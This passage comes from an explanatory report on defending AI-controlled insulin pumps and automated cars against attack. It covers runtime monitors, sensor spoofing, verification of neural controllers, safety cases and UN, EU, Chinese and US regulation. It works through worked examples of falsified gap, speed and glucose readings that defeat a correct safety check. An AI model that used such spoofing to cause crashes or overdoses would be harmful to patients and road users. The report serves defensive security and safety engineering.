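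The success rates for KnowSafe and the 2021 monitor aren't directly comparable, because the two papers define a hazard differently. In *KnowSafe*, any glucose level above 180 mg/dL counts as a hazard, so some of the hazards were mild. Each run also covered about 12 hours with no meals or exercise, which leaves out much of what makes dosing difficult. *KnowSafe* used recordings from real patients only to test the glucose forecasts, since testing the monitor's responses on patients would have been unsafe.

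In one of the harder tests, the simulated attacker knew how KnowSafe worked and paused the attack whenever continuing would have raised an alarm. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every run. An attacker who searched for the most harmful sequence of undetected doses might do better, but the test was still more demanding than those for *ROAST*, where the attacker didn't know a detector existed.

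Both monitors rely on accurate sensor data. Zhou and colleagues tested KnowSafe with false readings, using a separate detector to find them and earlier, trusted readings to estimate the patient's real state. The success rate fell only to 88.7%, but the share of runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. That result depends on detecting the attack, and the detector found every simulated attack only when its threshold was low enough. The paper leaves more advanced sensor attacks to other researchers.

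KnowSafe also gives up some of the simplicity that made Simplex attractive. Its trusted core now includes two neural networks and a planner, which are much harder to prove correct than a 25-line function. If an attacker finds inputs that the forecasting network gets wrong, the monitor might do nothing or issue a harmful correction. For now, GlucOS's approach seems better when a guarantee is needed, though KnowSafe's may give better treatment when one isn't.

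### A safe following distance for cars

For vehicles, the best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed them at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and described them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that RSS mainly breaks safety down into conditions that software can check, rather than prescribing how to drive. Any kind of planner can propose a manoeuvre, and a monitor can check it against the rules.

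The simplest rule says how far a car must stay behind the one in front. It assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2h

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed, ρ the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the least braking it will then apply, and h the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

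As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 5 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres. So

d = 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

If the gap shrinks below d, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over. It then provably won't hit the front car, because the gap must shrink to d before any collision, and d is by definition long enough for the rear car to stop. The distance d corresponds to the boundary of R in Simplex, and braking corresponds to the safe controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules for cars going in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

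The aim of RSS is that a car should never cause a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't prevent another driver from swerving into it. The guarantee also depends on the chosen values, and the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than h. If designers set h extremely high, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In this example, the required gap would grow to 54.35 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding which risks are reasonable.

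Suppose the real gap is 20 metres, but an attacker makes the sensors report 35. The check passes, because 35 is more than 29.35. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 54.35 metres to stop but has only 45. With the braking assumed above, it hits the front car at about 22 mph, even though the formula and the software that applies it are correct. A false speed has a similar effect. If the sensors report the front car's speed as 25 metres per second, the required gap falls to about 15 metres.

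If an attacker makes a gap look shorter than it is, RSS requires the car to brake. A monitor that strictly enforces this rule therefore gives the attacker a reliable way to cause the unnecessary stops described earlier.

### Independent sensors

A second source of data is the most direct protection against a false measurement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems, partly because this makes testing practical. Their target is fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show directly. They say about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate their design, because two independent systems should rarely fail together. An attacker may still deceive both systems with one object, like the 3D-printed traffic cone.

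An insulin system could use two glucose sensors and calculate the dose from the lower reading. An attacker would then have to raise both readings to cause an overdose, but would only have to lower one to make the system give too little insulin. With three sensors, the controller could use the middle reading. If only one reading is false, the middle one always lies between the two genuine ones. Few people would want to wear three sensors, though, and each one costs money and can irritate the skin.

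Asking for a finger-prick test before an unusually large automatic correction may be more practical. During the day, this would protect against a tampered CGM with little disruption. At night, the system would have to wake the user or give less insulin until morning, so treatment would be less effective if the high reading were real.

A controller can also limit the effect of undetected false data. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rewrite a controller so that it behaves identically in normal conditions but reduces how far a well-informed attacker can push the machine off course. The researchers tested the method only on simulated water tanks, and it needs enough uncompromised sensors to track the machine. If the attacker controls every sensor, it works only for processes that would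 stabilize without a controller.

### Protected hardware

A trusted core offers little protection if an attacker can rewrite it. GlucOS runs as an iPhone app and relies on the phone's operating system being secure, so malware that took over the phone could bypass the core. Some processors can run a small program in a protected area that the rest of the software can't read or change. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) used such an area to protect a check on a car's anti-lock brakes.

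The protected program compares the wheels' behaviour with what a working controller should produce. If the two differ too much, it switches to a second controller that has no outside connection. In a simulation, a car braking from 78 mph to 11 mph needed 62.87 metres. An attack on the brake controller's software added 27.81 metres. With the protected check, the attack added 0.99 metres, because the check detected it in 0.18 seconds. A much milder attack took 0.88 seconds to detect, and the check hardly helped, but that attack added less than a metre anyway.

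The check took at most about half a millisecond of a five-millisecond cycle, and far less with a precalculated table. Maintenance is a bigger problem. Longari and colleagues keep the protected program small because it is easier to verify, and they warn that an update mechanism would also give attackers a way in. Without updates, a mistake in the protected program might remain for the life of the car.

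This protection stops an attacker who controls the main software, including one who alters the controller's settings. It doesn't stop false measurements, because Longari and colleagues treat data from the car's internal network as trustworthy. A forged wheel speed would enter the protected area like a real one.

Nesti and colleagues use a different kind of separation. Their AI runs under Linux on one part of a chip, while a protected part handles the sensors, the motors and the monitor. An intruder in the Linux part can propose a bad command but can't send it to the motors directly. If the neural network's output doesn't arrive in time, the safe controller can act instead. This design adds some delay, and engineers have to decide which part will manage each device.

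### Physical limits

A cap on what the actuator can do limits the harm even when the sensors, the AI and the trusted core are all wrong. Suppose an insulin pump can't physically deliver more than 3 units an hour to a person who needs 0.8. Whatever the software commands, the excess is at most 2.2 units in the first hour, enough to lower this person's glucose by about 99 mg/dL. That is still dangerous, but the person has more time to notice than they would after a single large dose.

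With the same cap, a six-unit meal dose would take two hours to deliver, so glucose would rise much higher after eating. Huisman and colleagues note that researchers studying caps and similar defences often concentrate on security and say little about how the defences affect normal performance.

Speed limits suit some vehicles better than others. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only 10 metres from 10 m/s. A hardware limit of 10 m/s would make most attacks on a campus shuttle much less dangerous, but it would make a robotaxi unusable on freeways.

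### Safe states

A system still needs a fallback when its monitor rejects a command. GlucOS switches to manual mode, which prevents a malicious pump driver from giving extra insulin. But the driver can still interrupt treatment by altering a single command, which forces the user into manual mode. This tradeoff is good for an alert adult but much worse for a young child or someone asleep.

Stopping insulin for an hour or two is the best response to an overdose. A longer stop can cause the build-up of acids described earlier, and Venugopalan and colleagues found that stopping it could be dangerous when glucose was already high and little insulin was on board. A preset background rate doesn't use the CGM, so false readings can't change it. But it would keep giving 0.8 units an hour to someone who has just had an overdose. A sensible fallback might stop insulin briefly and then return to the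 background rate. The length of the pause would have to depend on the dose record, so the core must protect that record as carefully as its own code.

Zhou and colleagues object to fail-safe modes in general because they interrupt normal treatment, and want the monitor to keep treating the patient instead. Their approach is reasonable when the sensor is reliable and only the controller is under attack. If the readings may be false, continuing to adjust insulin automatically could cause the harm that the fallback is meant to prevent.

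Cars have a similar problem. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake to a stop in its lane in about four seconds, using very little information. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is much safer for the traffic behind, but the car may need to drive for another half a minute, find a gap and steer into it. If an attacker has deceived the sensors, the car would be using false data throughout.

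## Testing and formal proof against an attacker

Engineers usually judge a system's reliability by testing it many times and counting the failures. This works well for accidental faults but poorly for attacks, because an attacker chooses situations deliberately. To learn how a car or an insulin system would behave under attack, engineers have to search for its worst cases or prove that no case within stated limits is dangerous.

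### Why 10,000 successful tests prove little

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, the value at which n tests would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.03%. An insulin controller that makes 288 dose calculations a day and fails at that rate would fail about every 12 days, even without an attacker.

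The bound also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose one road scene in a million makes a car brake dangerously. A test of 10,000 random scenes would miss every such scene 99% of the time. The 0.03% bound would still be correct for ordinary driving, but it would not apply to an attacker who recreates the dangerous scene. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even then an attacker may need only one scene that makes the system fail.

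### Five kinds of test

| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How an error spreads through the control loop to a crash or an overdose, over thousands of runs too dangerous to try in reality | Anything the simulator's programmers omitted or got wrong |
| Automated scenario search | Rare failures that random tests would probably miss | Failures that the search rules don't describe |
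| Tests with real hardware | Delays, lost signals and shutdowns in real sensors, radios and computers | The real road or body, which a simulator still replaces |
| Closed-track trials | The stopping distances and collisions of a complete car | Ordinary traffic and rare situations, because each run is slow and expensive |
| Authorised attack exercises | Ways to combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack | Attacks that the team lacked the time, skill or permission to try |

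Of the first four methods, automated search is the closest to what an attacker does. PlanFuzz, for example, found nine flaws by searching for harmless scenes that make a car stop. But its rules covered only needless stops and delays, so it wouldn't have reported a planner that drove into something.

Hardware tests are useful because real devices can behave in ways their modelers did not expect. In the Imperial College and Nanyang test rig, for example, the glucose sensor kept running during the attack, which a pure simulation would probably not have shown.

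Track trials give the most direct evidence about crashes, but the samples are small. The Tesla that passed all ten tests at Mcity could still fail up to 26% of the time in those conditions, by the exact version of the calculation above. There is no ethical way to run equivalent trials of insulin systems.

In an authorised attack exercise, a company lets a team try to break into its product. A successful attack is strong evidence of a problem, much stronger than a failed attack is of security. The Jeep attack took two specialists three years, so a two-week exercise could easily have missed it.

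### What a good test reports

Published attack tests are hard to compare. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that some researchers count a single misclassification as a success, while others require the attack to evade the most popular defence. Researchers also rarely work out whether an attack would make the vehicle do anything dangerous, or in how many situations. Shared tests are also scarce. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviewed 237 papers and classed 79 as specific to autonomous systems. Of those, 33 were mainly about defences and only four introduced a dataset or benchmark.

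A good test report starts with the threat model, because a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could see and change. It then gives results for an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it. For example, some defences against lidar attacks look for the "shadow" that a hidden object leaves in the data. Curran and colleagues point out that an attacker might cover the shadow with a false signal. Engineers can check for such attacks by giving testers the full design of the defence and reporting the worst result the testers achieve.

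An adaptive attacker can also plan several steps ahead. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a way to calculate the best attack on a machine that moves between states, such as keeping its lane, slowing down, parking and standing still. Suppose an attacker wants a car to stop, and can make it slow down 60% of the time or start parking 30% of the time. If the attacker can then stop a slowing car 10% of the time and a parking car 50% of the time, slowing it first works 6% of the time and parking it first works 15% of the time, ignoring stops the car makes anyway. The better route starts with the step less likely to succeed, and a test of the lane-keeping software alone wouldn't reveal this. The method is at an early stage, and Choi and colleagues illustrate it on a simplified model of a car's decisions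 that they assume the attacker knows.

The report should also give physical outcomes. For a car, these include collisions, lane departures and stopping distances. For an insulin system, the most important are the lowest glucose level and the time spent below 54 mg/dL.

Tests of a defence should also measure how it affects normal performance. A monitor that blocks all insulin would pass every overdose test but leave the patient untreated, and a defence that never lets a car move would keep it from crashing into anything but make it useless. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, make decisions people can interpret, and use computing resources efficiently. These criteria are sensible, but none of them directly measures whether the vehicle avoids a crash, so physical results are still needed.

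### Local robustness and how to certify it

Tests can only sample the attacker's options, but a proof can sometimes cover all of them. A model is locally robust at an input x if its output stays acceptable for every change within a stated bound ε:

f(x + δ) is acceptable whenever every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the change to one reading, or to one colour value of one pixel. For an image classifier, "acceptable" usually means the label stays correct. For an insulin controller, it might mean the dose changes by at most 0.2 units. If one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, the basic dose formula meets this standard for reading errors up to 9 mg/dL, because 9/45 = 0.2.

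A neural network is too complicated for such a quick calculation, so researchers use a program called a verifier, which passes a range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must be between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no change within the bound can alter the answer.

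These ranges are often wider than they need to be. If a network calculates a − a, the result is always zero, but if a can vary by 0.2, a verifier that treats the two a's as unrelated gets a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers keep track of how values depend on each other. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases and check each one. The number of cases can grow so quickly that the verifier runs out of time.

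*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images and network | Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
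|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrower network | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, narrower network | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, narrower network | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certification lowers that figure by more than ten percentage points at the smaller bound and nearly 40 at the larger one. The proofs also take a lot of computing. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, and those attempts alone used about 35 days of running time.

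Those timeouts make the wider CIFAR-10 network hard to judge. It has the lower certified accuracy at a bound of 2, but if every unresolved image were robust, its score would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. Its lower score may only reflect that its robustness is harder to prove.

These results also cover attacks very different from those a car might face. A change of 2 on a scale of 255 is almost invisible, whereas a sticker changes a small area by much more, so the proofs don't cover it. The competition's object-detection task used a simplified detector and images only 52 pixels square. One indoor robotics task covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Each certificate applies to only one image, so a car would need a new proof for every frame to have the same guarantee.

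### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first looks for the most harmful allowed change to each example, then trains the network on the altered version. The aim is to find the θ that minimises

average over examples of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), for δ in Δ ]

where L measures the network's error, y is the correct answer, and Δ is again the set of changes within the attacker's reach. If the search for each harmful change takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual.

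The search rarely finds the true worst case, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee anything. Curran and colleagues say it makes a system much stronger against known attacks and might slightly worsen its normal performance. That is worthwhile if the attacker uses a method similar to the known ones, but a new kind of attack may still work. The certified networks in the table had stricter training that also reduces the worst-case error calculated by the verifier, which partly explains their lower accuracy.

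Adversarial training may also make a network easier to verify. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested two controllers for the same robot navigation task. The paper's own verifier, CLIPPER, took 865 seconds on the controller with standard training and 106 seconds on the one with adversarial training. Another verifier, CORA, took 265 seconds and 7 seconds. This comparison covers only one pair of networks.

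### Following a braking controller from assumptions to guarantee

A locally robust controller can still be dangerous, because local robustness concerns a single decision. Reachability analysis covers the whole control loop by computing every state that a controller and its physical system can enter under stated assumptions, then checking whether any are unsafe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find what could lead to them.

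One of the examples that Akinwande and colleagues verified is a cruise controller, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. It has to keep a safe gap when the car in front brakes. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The rear car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second.
- The front car brakes at about 2 m/s².
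- The controller knows the exact gap and speeds, and nothing outside the equations, such as a slope or a gust of wind, affects either car.
- The cars move in steps of a tenth of a second, for five seconds.

At every step, the gap must be at least

10 + 1.4v

metres, where v is the rear car's speed in metres per second.

The verifier starts with the whole range of possible states. The front car is initially 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second faster, so after the first step the gap is between 79.18 and 100.22 metres. The required gap is at most 52.28 metres, so the first step is safe. The verifier then calculates every acceleration the network could command in that range of states, uses the result to find the next range, and continues for 50 steps. If no range includes a gap that is too short, the controller is safe from every starting state the assumptions allow. There are infinitely many of these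 states, so they could not all be tested individually.

CLIPPER completed this proof in half a second. Four other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion. A tool can fail to reach a conclusion even when the car is safe, because the ranges it calculates are usually a little larger than the real ones. The excess can build up until the ranges include dangerous states that the car could never reach.

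Verification has recently become much faster for some tasks. An earlier tool took four and a half hours to verify a simple model of a car steering to a target, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Across the full set of tasks, CLIPPER proved six of the eight safety requirements that were true, failing on a drone with 12 state variables and on a docking spacecraft. No controller had much more than 500 neurons, so the method is practical for a small braking or dosing network but not yet for the networks that interpret a robotaxi's camera images.

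### When the sensor assumptions are wrong

The braking proof can be correct and still not protect a real car. Braking at 2 m/s² is gentle. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within four seconds, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

An attacker is more likely to exploit the assumption of exact measurements. Suppose the real gap is 79 metres but the sensors report 94. Both values are within the starting range, so checking that range wouldn't reveal the attack. If the sensors keep adding 15 metres, the rear car behaves as if the gap had started at 94. The proof then guarantees that the reported gap is long enough, not the real one. At 25 metres per second, the car needs 45 metres and might have only 30. Engineers could require an extra 15 metres, but no fixed margin is enough if the attacker can keep increasing the error.

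Newer methods include sensor errors in the calculation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a controller against the worst errors and disturbances within set limits. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimate the error limits from data. They find how large the errors usually are in each operating region, then widen the measurements by that amount before computing the reachable states.

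Error limits estimated from data work well for ordinary errors, as long as future errors resemble past ones. But an attacker can cause errors unlike any in the data, so the limits in a proof that covers attacks have to come from the threat model. For instance, a limit could be based on how far an attacker could shift a distance measurement before an independent sensor contradicted it.

A crash probability calculated from normal driving doesn't apply when an attacker can hide obstacles from the vehicle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) studies an emergency braking system that doesn't brake if its learned obstacle detector misses the obstacle, so the calculated chance of a crash depends heavily on how often the detector works.

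*ScenicProver* (2025) argues that a car keeps its distance by combining a computer-checked proof about the safety filter, manufacturers' guarantees about the sensors, and simulation with a target confidence of 99.9% for the conditions those guarantees don't cover. This is a practical way to handle parts that are too complicated to prove safe. But the 99.9% applies to the situations the simulator samples, not to those an attacker would choose. The argument also assumes an accurate speedometer, so a forged speed reading would undermine it even though the proof would still be valid.

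### When the model of the body is wrong

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved that an insulin controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL by showing that glucose can't cross either limit, rather than by computing every reachable state. At the upper limit, the controller provides enough insulin action to overcome the largest allowed meal, so glucose must fall. Near the lower limit, it stops commanding insulin action, and the body's own regulation outweighs the insulin action that remains, so glucose must rise. The proof assumes limits on the person's physiology, the size of meals, and the error in the controller's estimate of the person's state.

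In 300 simulations using the three-variable model behind the proof, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time. Singh and colleagues then tested the controller on six virtual patients in a more realistic 13-variable simulator. With three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time on average and never fell below 70 mg/dL. That would be an excellent result in a clinic, but the theorem guarantees 100%. The controller and the mathematics hadn't changed, so the shortfall came from the difference between the two models. The researchers acknowledge that extending the guarantee to the larger model is an open problem. They also plan to add the delays in absorbing insulin from under the skin and in CGM readings.

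Two of the assumptions seem fragile for other reasons. The model includes meals, which can raise glucose, but has no separate term for exercise, which can lower it. The other assumption is that estimation error stays within three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 will exceed that limit, or one every 31 hours with a reading every five minutes. Exceeding it briefly may do no harm, but an attacker who falsifies the readings can keep the error above the limit for hours. GlucOS's proofs have the same gap.

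### Checking the proof and its assumptions

Verifiers can also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to provide a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while solving 3,164 problems, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. The real number of errors may be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers don't use it.

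AI is making verifiers easier to build. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was made by "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI writes it. It scored within 3% of the winner and had no recorded errors. But engineers may rely on such verifiers even though few people have read their code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof of its positive results. A small, separate program could then check the proof, so it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

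A proof checker doesn't check whether a proof's assumptions are true. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend that makers of artificial organs list every assumption behind a proof and monitor the unproven ones while the device is in use. Several of this group work for a company that sells formal verification, and their claim that it leaves "nothing to chance" is too strong, but the recommendation is good. In the braking example, the car could measure the front car's deceleration and switch to emergency braking if it rose well above 2 m/s². To check the reported gap in the same way, the car would need a second sensor that the attacker hadn't spoofed.

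## Safety cases and regulation

A proof or a test covers only the conditions that engineers chose for it. A product therefore also needs a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that those conditions hold in real use and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators increasingly require safety cases, but most of their security rules concern networks and company procedures. Few rules require a manufacturer to find out what its product does when an attacker deceives the AI.

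### Analysing hazards and threats together

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out what could cause harm, and threat analysis to work out who could cause it deliberately and how. Companies often give the two jobs to separate teams, which can leave some attacks unexamined. For example, the safety team for an insulin system may treat sensor errors as random while the security team treats glucose readings mainly as private data, so neither team calculates the dose that a deliberately false reading would produce.

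STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson presented in 2013, combines safety and security analysis. It extends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards in control loops. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death from low glucose, and draw the control loop with all its commands and measurements. They then work out when each command would be dangerous and look for accidental and deliberate causes.

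| Dangerous command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin when the person doesn't need it | A faulty sensor reads too high | Someone replaces the readings with higher ones |
| No insulin when the person needs it | The user sleeps on the sensor and it reads too low | Someone repeatedly triggers the fallback |
| Insulin too late | The phone's battery runs out | Someone jams the radio link |
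| Insulin for too long | The pump follows an old command after losing its signal | Someone blocks the command to stop |

A blood test before any large correction protects against both causes in the first row, while authenticating the readings protects against only the deliberate one. Comparing safeguards this way is probably the method's main benefit. The method can also reveal conflicts. For example, Jha is concerned that tight security could lock out medical staff.

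Past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks, partly because a difficult attack can become easy once somebody publishes a tool for it. The FDA therefore recommends rating how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. These ratings are still judgements, and no method can guarantee that engineers have thought of every cause of harm.

### A safety case for false glucose data

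Suppose a manufacturer claims that false glucose data won't cause a dangerous overdose. That claim is too vague for a reviewer to assess, so the manufacturer restates it: false readings from the glucose sensor will not cause the device to lower an adult user's glucose below 54 mg/dL, provided that one unit of insulin lowers that user's glucose by no more than 45 mg/dL. The device in this example can deliver only one unit above the preset background supply until the user confirms the glucose level with a separate blood meter.

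| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system never exceeds the one-unit allowance without a blood test, whatever the sensor reports | A proof of the code that enforces the limit, and tests on the real pump |
| An attacker can't forge the blood test or change the limit | An attack exercise by a team with the full design |
| One unit lowers this person's glucose by at most 45 mg/dL | The person's dosing records |
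| Glucose is at least 100 mg/dL before the extra insulin acts | Readings from the glucose sensor |

If all four subclaims are true, the lowest possible level is

100 − 45 = 55

which is just above 54. But the evidence for the starting level comes from the same sensor whose readings the main claim assumes to be false. If the sensor reports 200 and the real level is 80, the extra unit could lower it to 35, which is low enough to cause a seizure. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, because the conclusion no longer follows, however good the rest of the evidence is.

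The manufacturer could reduce the allowance. To keep someone who starts at 80 from falling below 54, it could be at most

(80 − 54) / 45 ≈ 0.58 units

That would make the automation much less useful. Bringing a genuine reading of 200 down to 110 takes two units, so the user would need a blood test for most real corrections, including at night. The manufacturer could instead limit the claim to people who have just confirmed their level with a blood test. Either change might be reasonable, but the manufacturer can't keep both the original claim and the one-unit allowance.

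The dosing records are also weaker evidence than they look, because exercise can make a person much more sensitive to insulin. An argument that needs every subclaim fails if any one of them is wrong. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of four subclaims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

Safety cases can also fail because the people who write them have already decided that the product is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and he put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer whose job is to find defeaters seems the best protection against this, provided the reviewer can see the full design.

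### Vehicle standards

Regularly spaced fence posts can make a car's stereo cameras misjudge distance. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448, an international standard, should look for problems like this. An attacker can cause the same error by projecting a similar pattern onto a vehicle, but ISO 21448 does not cover attacks.

| Document | What it covers | Legal status | Evidence about deceived AI |
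|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Security of each vehicle type and of the manufacturer's procedures | Binding in the EU and other places that apply it, but not in the United States | Lists interference with sensors as a threat, but sets no test of recognition or driving |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security engineering from design to disposal, including threat analysis | Voluntary | A manufacturer can include deceived AI in its analysis, but no test is specified |
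| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that works as designed but can't handle the situation, or from foreseeable misuse | Voluntary | None about deliberate attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles, including training data and wrong outputs | Voluntary | Evidence about AI errors, but no required attack test |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary | The safety case has to address security, but there is no pass mark |

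Regulation 155 has the most legal force of the five. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2020), a site that tracks vehicle rules, it covers the approval of vehicles and of the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that this excludes a sticker on a stop sign, which doesn't touch any of the car's components, though an approval authority could reasonably disagree.

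The methods in ISO 21448 are useful for security, even though the standard excludes it. Engineers use them to look for dangerous situations that nobody has identified, and attackers look for these too. UL 4600 comes closest to what is needed because it requires an independent assessment and an argument about the whole vehicle. But a company could probably follow all five documents without ever testing how a moving car responds to a deceptive sign.

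### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. One version is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation for a partly different group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China.

The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that the regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by about 30 January 2027. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, which is very unlikely given the vote in June. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that more than half of the members voted and all of those supported the regulation.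 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) wrongly predicted that it would enter into force in about a month.

UN News reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after sale. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), either an authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on the country. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's test scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

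These requirements could cover deceived AI, but much depends on the reviewer. Researchers have published so many attacks on signs and sensors that a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable. A car that stops for one of the deceptive pictures in the survey by Ma and colleagues would also compare badly with a competent human, since most people surveyed didn't mistake the pictures for real signs. However, the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A reviewer who doesn't raise the subject of deceived AI may never see any evidence about it.

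Some places have gone further than the UN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It combines performance requirements and tests with evidence from the manufacturer that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A Chinese representative told the UN working group that China's rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

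### US federal rules

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. A robotaxi that has ordinary controls and meets those standards doesn't need federal approval of its driving software before sale, although a state may require a permit. The United States voted for the UN's Global Technical Regulation, but NHTSA would have to put the requirements into US law through its own rulemaking, which Inside Global Tech (2026) calls a lengthy and uncertain process.

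NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. It also has a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to the engineering body SAE to help develop a national standard, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

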